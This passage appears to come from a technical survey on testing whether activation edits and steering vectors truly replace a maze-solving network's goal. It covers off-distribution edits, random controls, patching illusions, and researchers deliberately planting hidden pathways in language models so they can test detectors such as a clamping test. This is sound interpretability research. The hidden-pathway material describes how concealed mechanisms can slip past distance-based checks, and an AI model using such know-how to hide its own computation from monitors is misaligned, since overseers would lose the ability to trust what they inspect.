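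An edit meant to give an agent a new kind of goal may instead expose an old preference. Suppose an agent first learned to collect crosses and later learned to collect rings. An edit that weakens its response to rings could send it to crosses, and an experimenter who had chosen crosses as the new target would mistake this for success. To rule this out, one can first measure the unedited agent's preferences between all the objects and choose a target that it never favored.

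The study is limited because Brown and Young trained each agent only once and used a single network design. That design probably affects which features attract an agent most, since earlier research had found that convolutional networks favor shape over color. A version of the model that ignored the order of training predicted preferences almost as well as the full version, so the order had only a modest effect overall.

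### Telling an imitation from a new goal

The most useful test places a real goal object away from the location the edit targets. In the maze, the experimenter aims the edit at B and runs the network twice, once with no cheese and once with real cheese at A. If the edit changed the goal, the cheese at A should make no difference. If the edit only made the network act as if there were cheese at B, the mouse should sometimes go to A. For example, a fall in arrivals at B from 90% to 50% would show that real cheese still attracts the mouse.

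The single-activation edit can distort this test because it is about nine times as strong as the natural signal in its channel, so the mouse may choose a false cheese over a real one simply because the false one's signal is larger. In three hand-picked mazes shown by Mini and colleagues, the mouse ignored the real cheese and went to the edited location. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with weaker edits and with the real cheese at different distances. A mouse that pursues cheese should switch to the real one when it is close enough. The experimenter should compare the results with the unedited network's choices between two real cheeses, since the network was never trained on mazes with two.

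*ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter form of competition for robots. It placed several candidate objects in a scene and replayed the same starting state with instructions naming different objects. A policy passed only if it went for the right object under every instruction. Ten trained policies passed on 3.9% of 1,000 starting states. Choosing without regard to the instruction would have passed on 16%, and an agent built on GPT-6 passed on 88%. The policies mostly went for the same object whatever the instruction, and succeeded when the instruction happened to name that object.

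Retargeting experiments can use the same rule. The experimenter picks several targets in one maze, aims the edit at each in turn from the same start, and counts the maze as a success only if the mouse reaches the right target every time. An edit that only pulls the mouse toward one fixed place therefore fails. In another test, Li and colleagues swapped the positions of a red and a blue object, which distinguishes a preference for an object from a preference for its place. They also replaced internal representations with those from a run under another instruction, and found that the predicted actions could change without the other run's goal transferring.

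Some edits may only strengthen the network's pull toward something it can already see, such as a corridor leading to the top right. Choosing a target with no attractive feature tests for this. If B is an ordinary square in the middle of a corridor, such an edit has nothing there to strengthen and should fail. The test does not detect an edit that imitates cheese at B, because that edit creates the attraction itself.

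The third test puts B close in a straight line but far by path, for instance just behind a wall. A network that only drifts toward what it sees should get stuck near the wall, while one that pursues B should take the long way, even if it first leads away from B. The baseline is the unedited network's behavior with real cheese at B, because a longer path also makes that network less likely to go there.

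| What the edit does | Real cheese also at A | Plain square as target | Target near in a straight line, far by path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates a false cheese | Sometimes goes to A | Reaches B | Acts as it does with real cheese at B |
| Strengthens the pull of something visible | Goes to whatever attracts it most | Ignores B | Gets stuck near the wall |
| Changes the goal | Goes to B | Reaches B | Takes the long way to B |

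An imitation can still pass all three tests if the edit creates a false cheese at B and also erases the network's record of the real one, because the real cheese then can't draw the network toward A. Setting one activation doesn't do this, since the other cheese-tracking channels still register the real cheese, but patching all of them at once might. The remaining option is to decode the network's own map, as Arghal and colleagues did. In larger grids, their model's moves made more sense when they allowed for several possible goal positions, so the experimenter should look for a false cheese at B even if the map shows A as the most likely position.

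## Edits that push activations outside their normal range

When an edit imitates cheese, the mouse does something familiar and walks to cheese. Other edits produce activations that no ordinary input would, which researchers call off-distribution. The single-activation edit in the maze study, for example, sets an activation to +5.5 when its normal value at the cheese is about 0.6. Training never exposed the later layers to such values, so their output may have little to do with how the network normally chooses where to go.

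Sometimes the edit breaks the policy, and the mouse reaches the target through aimless movement or an old habit. Sometimes the network does what the experimenter wanted, but through a computation that it never uses on ordinary inputs. A few simple measurements will expose the first problem, but the second is much harder to recognize.

### When the policy breaks

The clearest sign of damage is a policy that no longer prefers any action, which for the maze mouse means giving each action a probability of 0.2. Damage can also make the mouse stand still or push against walls. To measure this, the experimenter adds the probabilities of standing still and of moving into a wall, averages this sum over all open squares, and compares the result with the unedited network's. If the average rises from 0.03 to 0.30, the edit has harmed the network's general skill, even if the mouse still reaches the target.

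It is harder to notice when the mouse falls back on a habit, because it still moves competently. If an edit destroys the network's information about the cheese, the mouse heads for the top right, as it does in mazes without cheese, and reaching any target on the way counts as a success. To check for this, the experimenter can compute $D$, the average difference in action probabilities, between the edited network in a maze with cheese and the unedited network in the same maze without it. A value near 0 means that the edit mostly had the same effect as removing the cheese and didn't supply a new target.

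Another check is to test the network on an ordinary task, with real cheese at B and the edit also aimed at B. The edited network should do at least as well as the unedited network on the same task. If it does worse, the edit is damaging something, because failing to redirect the network wouldn't hurt its performance when the cheese is already at B.

### Measuring the size of an edit

The size of an edit means little until the experimenter compares it with how much the activations normally vary. For a single activation, the comparison is with the range it covers over many ordinary mazes. For a steering vector, a natural yardstick is how far the activations move when the thing in question really changes. With $s_B$ again standing for situation $s$ with the cheese moved to B, the relative size is

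$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \alpha v\rVert}{\operatorname{median}_s \lVert h(s_B)-h(s)\rVert}.$$

At $\rho = 1$, the edit moves the activations as far as moving the cheese does. At $\rho = 10$, it moves them ten times as far, and its success could easily depend on values the later layers have never received.

Two edits of the same length can do very different amounts of damage, depending on their direction. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models steering in language models as movement along a straight line through activation space. Ordinary activations lie on or near a curved surface in that space, called the activation manifold. As steering moves activations off this surface, the language model's general ability declines, slowly if the line runs nearly parallel to the surface and quickly if it cuts across it.

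For this reason, the experimenter should measure the effect at many sizes, not only the one that works best. A useful plot shows the score at the target, the wall-and-standing-still probability, and the score of a random control, all against $\rho$. Ideally, the target score starts to rise near $\rho = 1$ and keeps rising well before general skill falls. If it rises only once the mouse begins to bump into walls, the damage itself is probably causing the arrivals. The plot also shows how narrow the successful range is. For example, a curve through the sizes that Mini and colleagues tried would show whether +5.5 is typical of the range or a peak.

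### What random controls can rule out

Mini and colleagues worried that subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse ignore the cheese simply by scrambling the network, so they tested the effect of random noise. The noise left the policy somewhat incoherent, whereas the mouse still walked competently toward the top right after the cheese vector was subtracted.

The test rules out the edit's size alone as the explanation only because the team looked at the whole policy. An incoherent mouse also reaches the cheese less often, so if the team had recorded only the probability of heading for the cheese, the noise might have looked like a partial success.

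The noise test doesn't rule out that scrambling only the activations near the cheese would make the mouse ignore it without harming its navigation. The cheese mostly affects activations near its own position in the picture, so the cheese vector leaves the network's representation of distant walls mostly unchanged. If the random numbers covered the whole layer evenly, they disturbed that representation too. A matching control would add noise only where the cheese vector has large entries. The +5.5 edit needs its own control, such as setting the same position to +5.5 in one of the 117 channels that don't visibly track the cheese.

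One random edit is not enough. Suppose an experimenter tries $n$ random edits and $b$ of them do at least as well as the real one. If the real direction were no better than a random one, the chance of it ranking this high would be

$$p = \frac{b+1}{n+1}.$$

With five random edits, as in the Sokoban study, $p$ cannot fall below about 0.17, even if the real edit outperforms all of them. With 99 random edits, it can reach 0.01.

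Random directions can also score surprisingly well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026), a survey of how networks store more features than they have dimensions, reports that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A high score may therefore be close to chance.

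A random vector can be too weak a control. In a layer with 32,768 activations, it typically has only about 1/181 of its length along any one direction, so it barely changes activations along the directions that the network uses for walls, corners or cheese. A stricter control takes the change in activations caused by something unrelated to the target, such as moving a distant wall, and scales it to the steering vector's length. If that edit also sends the mouse to B, the steering vector's success had little to do with its supposed meaning.

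### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Patching can also produce activations that never occur in a real run, even though every patched value comes from one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a short proof of this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*.

Suppose a layer has two activations, and the network's ordinary activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$ around a center $c$. Take one point at the far right of the disc, $c + (r, 0)$, and another at the top, $c + (0, r)$. Now patch the first coordinate of the right-hand point into the top one. The result is $c + (r, r)$, and its distance from the center is

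$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r.$$

In the worst cases, each number occurs in ordinary runs, but the two never occur together. If ordinary points are spread evenly over the disc and the experimenter picks both points at random, about 9.5% of patches land outside it.

Grant and colleagues also prove more generally that if mixing coordinates from any two ordinary points always gives another ordinary point, then the ordinary points include every combination of the values that each coordinate takes. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes have this property. Real activations are unlikely to form such a box, because their coordinates tend to vary together.

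The patches in the maze study pushed activations outside their normal range by combining information from two mazes. After a patch, the eleven cheese-tracking channels carried the other maze's cheese location, while any cheese-related information in the other 117 channels still came from the original maze. Wall information also came from both mazes. This mismatch may explain some of the 11% of decisions that changed when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

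Grant and colleagues then measured the problem in language models for three common methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, passing activations through a sparse autoencoder, and patching along trained directions. All three produced activations that were further from natural activations than two samples of natural activations were from each other. They stressed that this doesn't make the methods invalid, because some divergence is harmless.

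### Harmless and harmful divergence

A divergence may have no effect on the later layers. If the next step multiplies the activations by a matrix $W$, then any change $v$ with $Wv = 0$ leaves the result unchanged, because $W(h+v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$. The maze network is a partial example. The computation after the edited layer begins by replacing every negative number with zero, so changing an activation from −0.2 to −0.1 has no effect there. But a shortcut connection also carries the layer's values past that step, so the change can still affect the mouse's choice of action.

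In another harmless case, the network uses only the sign of an activation. An edit may then give that activation a positive value that never occurs alongside the other activations, and the behavior stays the same.

Divergence does harm when it wakes up part of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues call such a part a hidden pathway, and they give a small example that one can work through by hand. A layer has four activations and feeds three units, each of which outputs zero when its sum is negative:

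$$
\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}
$$

The network answers "A" if $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$ is positive, and "B" otherwise. Ordinary A inputs produce $(1,0,1,0)$ or $(0,1,1,0)$, which activate $u_1$ and $u_2$ respectively. Ordinary B inputs produce $(0,0,1,0)$ or $(0,0,1,1)$, which activate none of the three. No ordinary input activates $u_3$.

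To turn B into A, an experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. The B input $(0,0,1,0)$ becomes $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, which activates only $u_3$, a unit that the network doesn't use for any real A input. The other B input becomes $(0.5,0.5,1,0.5)$ and activates $u_1$, which real A inputs do use. Both edited inputs get the answer A, so counting answers would not distinguish the two cases.

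The example also shows that the average of a class's inputs can fall outside that class. The midpoint of the two A inputs is $(0.5,0.5,1,0)$, which activates no unit, so the network classifies it as B. A steering vector built from class averages targets this kind of midpoint.

Hidden pathways can also cause failures that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third answer, "C", and a number representing the context. No unedited input gets the answer C when that number is below 1. After the edit, the first B input gives the wanted answer, A, when the number is below 0.75, but switches to C above that. An experimenter who tested only low values would conclude that the edit was safe. In a maze, an edit that works in the tested layouts could fail in a new one because the new layout combines with activations that the edit pushed off-distribution.

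Whether a divergence matters depends on the claim. An edit that works through a hidden pathway still shows that edits can control the network. But to support the claim that the network has a goal and that the edit replaced it, the edit has to work through the computation the network normally uses to pursue goals.

### The dispute over patching illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raised the same worry earlier about edits that change activations along a single direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* starts with a network that returns its input $x$. The network has three hidden units, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and its output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$.

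Patching along a direction replaces only the part of the activations that lies along it. If we patch along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, the patch adds 2 to both $h_1$ and $h_2$. The units become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The unit that actually carries the input, $h_3$, still holds 1. The other 4 comes through $h_2$, which is 0 in every ordinary run, so this direction only appears to store the input.

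The direction works by combining two units that are useless on their own. Unit $h_1$ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while unit $h_2$ can affect the output but doesn't vary without the patch. The patch uses the variation in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2. They gave it text such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave the milk to", which it should complete with "Mary". To find a direction that controls which name the model picks, they used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it produces the wanted answer. They searched in one internal sublayer that earlier research had found to contribute almost nothing to this task, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

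For each direction, they measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared. Values above 100% mean the preference reversed on average. They then removed the part of the direction that later computation can't read and measured again. The last column shows how often patching along the full direction made the model pick the wrong name.

| Where the direction lies | Full direction | Without the unread part | Whole activation patched | Wrong name picked |
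|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sublayer | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% | 4.2% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% | 74.8% |

In the sublayer, most of the effect depended on a part that can't affect the output by itself, and patching the whole sublayer did not reproduce the effect. In the residual stream, all three versions of the patch agreed. The test names and sentences were not in the training data, so the result was not a failure to generalize. A stronger direction could be found in the sublayer even after its weights were replaced with random numbers.

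Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group had developed distributed alignment search, object to both the definition and the evidence in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that failing the check doesn't prove an illusion, because the check also rejects the direction that everyone agrees is right. In the three-unit network, that direction is $h_3$ alone. Part of it lies in directions that cancel out in the output, and removing that part leaves only 20% of the effect, so patching 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

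Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, but the sublayer direction changed its answer only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A large percentage on the preference measure doesn't require any change in behavior. For example, if the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has fallen by about half, but the answer stays the same. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues expect such directions to work only for that pair.

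Makelov and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argued that a network's output usually depends on several components, so a component that accounts for half of the preference matters, and three such components together would reliably change the answer.

Both sides accept that training can find directions that work by making a normally constant part of the network vary, and for retargeting this matters more than their disagreement over the word "illusion". Judging by the three-unit network, holding each unit within the range it covers in ordinary runs is a better check than removing the unread part. This check gives the right result for both patches. After the misleading patch, it returns $h_2$ to 0, and the output drops from 5 to 1. After the patch along $h_3$, all the units are already in range, so the output stays at 5.

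### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

In a real network, nobody knows which edits work for the right reason, so a check for this can't be tested. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by planting hidden pathways themselves. They used four language models ranging from 124 million to 7 billion parameters (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B).

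Each planted unit watches one direction in the input to a late layer and activates only when the value exceeds the highest one found in any of the test prompts. On ordinary prompts it therefore stays silent, and the model's answers don't change. When an edit pushes the activations past that threshold, the unit can influence the answer. Liu and Chen planted 24 such units at a time, in four versions:

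- new units that write directly to the output
- extra input to one existing neuron
- extra input to 64 existing neurons
- extra input to 128 existing neurons, each kept within its ordinary range, so that only the combination is unusual

The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 edits, including full patches, average-difference vectors at various strengths, and trained directions. Whenever an edit produced the wanted answer, they repeated the edit with the planted units switched off. If the answer changed back, the edit had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

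They then tested whether the usual measures of distance from normal activations could detect these wrong-mechanism successes. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it places a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success farther from normal than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. One measure was the distance to the nearest ordinary activation, and another, local PCA distance, was the distance to a flat patch fitted through the closest ordinary activations. Neither scored above 0.62 in any setting. On the he-or-she task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, which is worse than chance.

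Scores below 0.5 mean that edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were closer to normal than those that succeeded genuinely. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking push can change the answer through a planted pathway, while a genuine change often needs a larger one. The distances did better across all edits, including failed ones, with scores up to 0.84. They are therefore somewhat useful for spotting edits that disturb hidden pathways, but not for judging successful edits, which are the ones an experimenter wants to interpret.

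Given this result, showing that the edited activations in a retargeting experiment lie close to ordinary ones doesn't establish that the network reached the target by its normal route. The experimenter also has to look at what the later layers did.

### The clamping test

Liu and Chen's own test, which they call Hidden-Pathway Contribution, is the range check from the three-unit example, applied to the layers after the edit. It has four steps:

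1. Run the unedited model on many ordinary inputs. For each possible answer and each unit in the later layers, record the range that the unit covers when the model gives that answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Run the edited model. Note its answer and its margin $m$, the score of one candidate answer minus the score of the other.
3. Run it again with the same edit, but force every unit in the later layers into the range recorded for that answer. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the corrected values from the one before. Call the new margin $m_{\text{clamp}}$.
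4. Compute how much of the margin disappeared, as a fraction of a typical margin on ordinary inputs:

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \operatorname{sign}(m)\,(m - m_{\text{clamp}})\right)}{\operatorname{median}_x |m(x)|}.$$

Suppose the typical margin is 4 and an edit produces a margin of 3 for the wanted answer. If clamping lowers the edited margin to 2.8, the score is 0.05, so the answer hardly depended on unusual activity. If clamping lowers it to −1, the score is 1 and the answer flips back.

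The table shows how well the nearest-neighbor distance and two versions of the clamping test identified wrong-mechanism successes. Each cell gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the four models and two tasks. The version in the last column first moves each layer's activations onto a flat patch through nearby ordinary activations, then clamps them.

| Planted pathway | Nearest neighbor | Clamping | Clamping after projection |
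|---|---|---|---|
| New units | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| One existing neuron | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| 128 neurons, each in range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Clamping scored between 0.82 and 1.00 whenever individual units left their ordinary range. This is partly by design, because clamping the new units does almost the same thing as switching the pathway off. Liu and Chen therefore treat this case only as a basic check.

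The 128-neuron version is the more important test, and clamping mostly fails it because no single neuron's activation is unusual, which leaves the clamp nothing to correct. In the three larger models, the scores were between 0.39 and 0.70. Projection raised them to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen's is-or-are task, but not on Qwen's he-or-she task, where no method was reliably better than chance. Liu and Chen consider this kind of pathway an open problem.

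The results also vary from run to run. In a repeat of one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware, with the same code and settings, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and some AUROC scores changed by up to 0.21. The conclusions rest on averages over many experiments, so a researcher with a single network should expect noisier results.

The test could be adapted to the maze network. At a decision square, the two candidate answers would be the turn toward B and the turn the unedited mouse would take. The comparison runs would be those in which the unedited mouse turned toward B because real cheese was there. A high score would mean that the +5.5 edit redirects the mouse through activity that real cheese never causes. A low score would not rule out a false cheese, since an edit that imitates cheese perfectly would use the normal computation throughout.

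### Trained edits find hidden pathways

Hand-built edits activate hidden pathways by accident, whereas training favors edits that use them. Liu and Chen trained directions on models that contained the planted units. On the he-or-she task, with the three versions that push individual units out of range, 81% to 100% of the successes depended on the planted pathway. Gradient descent favors whatever changes the answer most easily, and the planted pathway changed it more easily than the model's own computation did. On the is-or-are task in GPT-2, where the natural signal was strong, only 0.2% to 7% of the successes depended on the planted pathway.

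They also excluded the part of the activations where the genuine signal was strongest and trained the directions again. In GPT-2's he-or-she task, 12% to 26% of the edits still succeeded, and every success depended on a planted pathway. A researcher who found a working direction in the remaining part of the activations might conclude that the model stores the information there too.

The same risk applies to optimizing a vector until a network reaches B. The optimization rewards only arrival, so it does not favor the network's normal way of heading for a place. Choosing the size of an edit by trial and error is a milder form of the same search. Where possible, it is better to edit a part of the network that all the information must pass through, such as the residual stream, because Makelov and colleagues consider such false directions less likely there.

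Planted pathways show what could happen but not how often it happens, so Liu and Chen ran the clamping test on the original models and counted the successful edits that lost more than a typical margin. For full patches, average-difference vectors and trained directions, at most 0.8% of successful edits lost that much in GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, and none did in Qwen. Even in Pythia-6.9B, where directions trained outside the main signal sometimes succeeded in more than half the cases, none of 2,232 successes lost that much.

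Qwen was the exception. For directions trained at the last word of the prompt with only one or four main components of the signal excluded, about 30% of successes on the is-or-are task (49 of 154 and 47 of 155) lost more than a typical margin, compared with 12% to 14% on the he-or-she task. Nobody planted a mechanism in these models, so there is no way to confirm that these edits used the wrong one. Clamping can also exaggerate the problem when the correction changes what later layers compute.

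The low rates elsewhere are evidence against only those hidden pathways that push individual units outside their normal range. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes when individual units left their range, and at most 2.6% when they didn't. If the original models contain pathways that work through unusual combinations of ordinary values, the survey would have missed nearly all of them. The rates also don't transfer to a small maze network whose edited activation is nine times its normal size, because they come from language models choosing between two words.

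### Keeping edits within the normal range

Instead of testing an edit afterward, a researcher can build it so that it stays close to ordinary activations. Grant and colleagues did this for trained directions with a method they call the counterfactual latent loss. For each edit, they take ordinary inputs that already have the properties that the edit is supposed to produce, and average their activations. This average, $h_{\text{CL}}$, becomes a target. While training the direction, they add a penalty for ending up far from it:

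$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}}),$$

where $\hat h$ is the edited activation.

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to the natural ones without making the edits less accurate. In a small artificial network, a version of the penalty reduced this distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes that had not been used to find them.

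Grant and colleagues point out that a smaller divergence reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't remove it. Liu and Chen's results support this, since distance from ordinary activations was a poor way to identify wrong-mechanism successes. Penalizing unusual activity in the later layers may protect better. Liu and Chen applied such a penalty to trained directions in GPT-2. On the he-or-she task, with pathways that push individual units out of range, the share of successes that depended on a planted pathway fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't work for directions trained away from the genuine signal, where at least 92% of the remaining successes still used the planted pathway. Liu and Chen haven't tried it on the larger models.

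For steering vectors, the equivalent is to follow the curve on which ordinary activations lie. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For days of the week, the curve is a loop with the days in order.

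An ordinary steering vector from Monday to Thursday goes straight across the loop. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, the midpoint of that line would be only about 0.22 of the radius from the center, and no day would lie near it. Steering along the straight line made the model's output jump between days that are not neighbors, and around the middle the model sometimes gave unrelated words higher probability than any day. Steering along the curve moved the output smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. Months, letters and ages gave similar results.

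*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports the same contrast in a language model whose activations track the mean of a distribution of numbers. Steering along a straight line pushed the model's predictions far from the intended distribution, and steering along a fitted curve kept them much closer. Both curve-fitting methods need examples with known answers, while *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the surface from unlabeled activations. It scores paths with a measure from Wurgaft and colleagues, which adds up how far the model's outputs stray from its ordinary outputs along each path.

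In the experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, straight-line and curved steering start and end at the same averages of normal activations, so curved steering improves only the points in between. It therefore helps most when the experimenter doesn't know how far to push or wants an intermediate value. In the maze network, the activations halfway along a straight line from "cheese at A" to "cheese at B" represent a faint cheese at both A and B. Halfway along the curve, they would represent one full-strength cheese somewhere between the two.

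None of these experiments replaced a goal, and keeping activations in their normal range may make that harder. An edit that stays in this range can only produce states the network already visits. If a network has only ever sought cheese, it mostly walks to B when the cheese is there, so an edit built from those states is likely to change its information about where the cheese is but not its goal. Replacing the goal may be easier in a network that learned to pursue several targets, because its ordinary activations may include states in which it pursues each of them. For a target that the network never pursued in training, the experimenter may have to choose between an edit that pushes activations outside their normal range and one that can't express the new goal.

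## New routes, obstacles and new starting points

An experimenter can test whether an edit has changed what a network pursues by keeping the edit fixed and changing the situation around it. The mazes that Mini and colleagues used make this difficult because they have no loops, so only one path leads to the target. A wall on that path makes the target unreachable, whether an edit or real cheese draws the mouse there. If the path stays open, a mouse that seeks the target and a mouse that follows a fixed list of turns take the same route. The experimenter therefore has to add loops.

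### Building the mazes

Opening one wall square between two corridors of a standard maze adds exactly one loop, made up of the opened square and the path that already joined the two corridors. The mouse gains a second route to the target only if its old route enters the loop at one square and leaves it at another. A short program can try every wall square, keep those that create a second route, and choose one that makes the two routes about equally long.

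If the experimenter then fills a square without side branches on the old route, the maze again has exactly one path between any two squares, like every maze the network trained on. The maze with a loop is unfamiliar to the network. An experimenter who worries about this can skip the loop and compare two single-path mazes that differ in one opened square and one filled square. The start and target are the same in both, but the routes differ.

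One small layout has room for most of the tests:

```
A  #  #  #  #
.  .  .  .  .
.  #  #  #  .
S  #  #  #  B
.  #  #  #  .
.  .  .  .  .
```

The mouse starts at S. The real cheese is at A, three steps up, and the experimenter aims the edit at B, which is eight steps away in either direction around the loop. The path to A doesn't cross B, so an unedited mouse heading for the cheese can't reach B by accident.

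The edit has to be identical in every layout, which is easy with the single-activation edit. Patching takes more care, because activations recorded in a maze with cheese at B also carry information about that maze's walls. If the experimenter makes a new recording in each test layout, the patch may supply the new route along with the target. Using one recording for every test is safer, if it comes from a maze whose walls differ from those in the test layouts.

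Each layout also needs runs with the random control, which uses a new direction in each maze, and runs in the reference condition, which has real cheese at B.

### Precedents in animal research

Psychologists had a similar problem with rats, because a rat that reliably reaches food may have learned either a series of turns or the food's location. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) proposed that a rat expects food at a location if, when its usual path is blocked, it takes the path pointing there. They trained rats on a roundabout path, then blocked it and offered twelve long new paths. Of the 53 rats that chose one, 19 took the path that led almost exactly to the food, compared with the four or five expected if the choices had been spread evenly.

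The same researchers used a cross-shaped maze with starts in opposite arms. Whyte (2009), in *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats*, reports that all the rats that had to go to a fixed place learned the task, but only three of the eight that had to make a fixed turn learned it within 72 trials. Critics pointed out that the fixed place also lay in a fixed direction from the junction. When they shifted the maze sideways to separate place from direction, the place group made the most errors.

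More training can change whether rats return to a learned place or repeat a learned turn. In *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, Packard and McGaugh (1996) trained rats from one arm of a maze and tested them from the opposite arm. Most went to the old place after 28 trials, and most repeated the old turn after 28 more. Goodman (2021) concludes in *Place vs. Response Learning* that either kind of learning can dominate, depending on the conditions.

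Brain stimulation is a closer analogy to an activation edit. Stimulating the hypothalamus can make a rat eat, and many researchers concluded that the current evoked hunger. Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski disputed this in *Modification of motivated behavior elicited by electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus* (1968). According to Chisholm's *Electrically elicited behavior in the rat* (1971), they gave rats food, water and wood, then took away whichever one the stimulated rat used. The same current came to produce a different behavior just as reliably, which is hard to explain if it specifically evoked hunger.

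### Blocking the route in use

The experimenter first runs the edited network in the open layout and records which route the mouse takes. If the mouse in the example usually takes the top route, the experimenter then blocks that route by filling the middle square of the top row. The bottom route is also eight steps long, so a drop in arrivals can't be due to a longer walk.

The top is also the better side to block, because the first two moves along it are the first two moves toward the cheese at A. With the top blocked, a mouse heading for B has to start by going down, which an unedited mouse has no reason to do. For the network that Mini and colleagues studied, the better side to block is the one that passes closest to the top right, since the mouse tends to go there anyway.

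Any new wall changes the network's input image, and that alone might stop an edit from working. To check this, the experimenter adds a wall of the same size where it blocks neither route, such as at the tip of a dead end. If arrivals fall just as much with this sham block, the edit is sensitive to layout changes in general, and the result of the real block is weak evidence about routes.

The maze network receives the whole maze at every step, so a wall near B could change its very first move. If the network reacted only to nearby walls, the mouse would walk up to the block and turn around. If the network also had no memory, the mouse might then move back and forth between the same few squares until the episode ended. Recording where failed runs end is therefore useful. A mouse pressed against the new wall suggests that the edit pushes it toward particular moves, while a mouse at A suggests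 that the old goal is still active.

The timing of the block matters only if the network has memory. For a memoryless network, adding the wall after three steps is the same as starting the mouse from its current square with the wall already in place. A network with memory may have stored a route by then. Blocking the path before the first step tests whether the network can find a route to B, while blocking it midway tests whether the network can abandon one route and find another.

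In most mazes, the remaining route is longer than the blocked one, so the mouse has more chances to go wrong. If each step is correct with probability 0.95, the chance of making no mistakes is about 66% over eight steps and 44% over sixteen. The experimenter should therefore set the step limit separately for each layout, for example at twice the number of steps the unedited network typically takes to reach the real cheese.

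### Opening a shortcut

In the example, opening the three wall squares between S and B cuts the trip from eight steps to four. The experimenter counts the runs that go through the opening, since a mouse that takes the long way also arrives, and compares that count with how often the unedited network uses the opening to reach real cheese. The comparison is needed because a network trained on single-path mazes never had to choose between two routes, and it may choose badly even when it seeks real cheese.

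An edit that pushes "right" everywhere would also send the mouse through this opening. One way to test for this is to rotate the layout 90 degrees, so that the shortcut begins with "up" or "down", and move the edit to B's new position without otherwise changing it.

A sharper test uses a false shortcut, in which the experimenter opens only the first two of the three squares, leaving a dead end one wall short of B. If the mouse drifts toward B because B is near, it should walk in and get stuck, but if it seeks B as the unedited network seeks real cheese, it should avoid the dead end about as often as that network does. The real and false shortcuts differ by a single square, so a difference in behavior between them is hard to attribute to anything else in the picture.

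### Starting from the other side

In the example, the mouse must move down to reach B from the top-right corner and up to reach it from the bottom-right corner. An edit that only raises the score for "up" gets the mouse to B only from the bottom-right corner. Across an experiment, each of the four moves should be the correct first move equally often.

Testing from opposite starting points is not enough, for the reason critics gave about the rats. Suppose a corridor runs up and down, with B at the end of a branch to its right. The mouse has to turn toward the right of the picture at the junction whether it starts at the top or the bottom, so an edit that adds a preference for "right" at junctions could pass from both ends. The experimenter also needs layouts where B is to the left of the junction.

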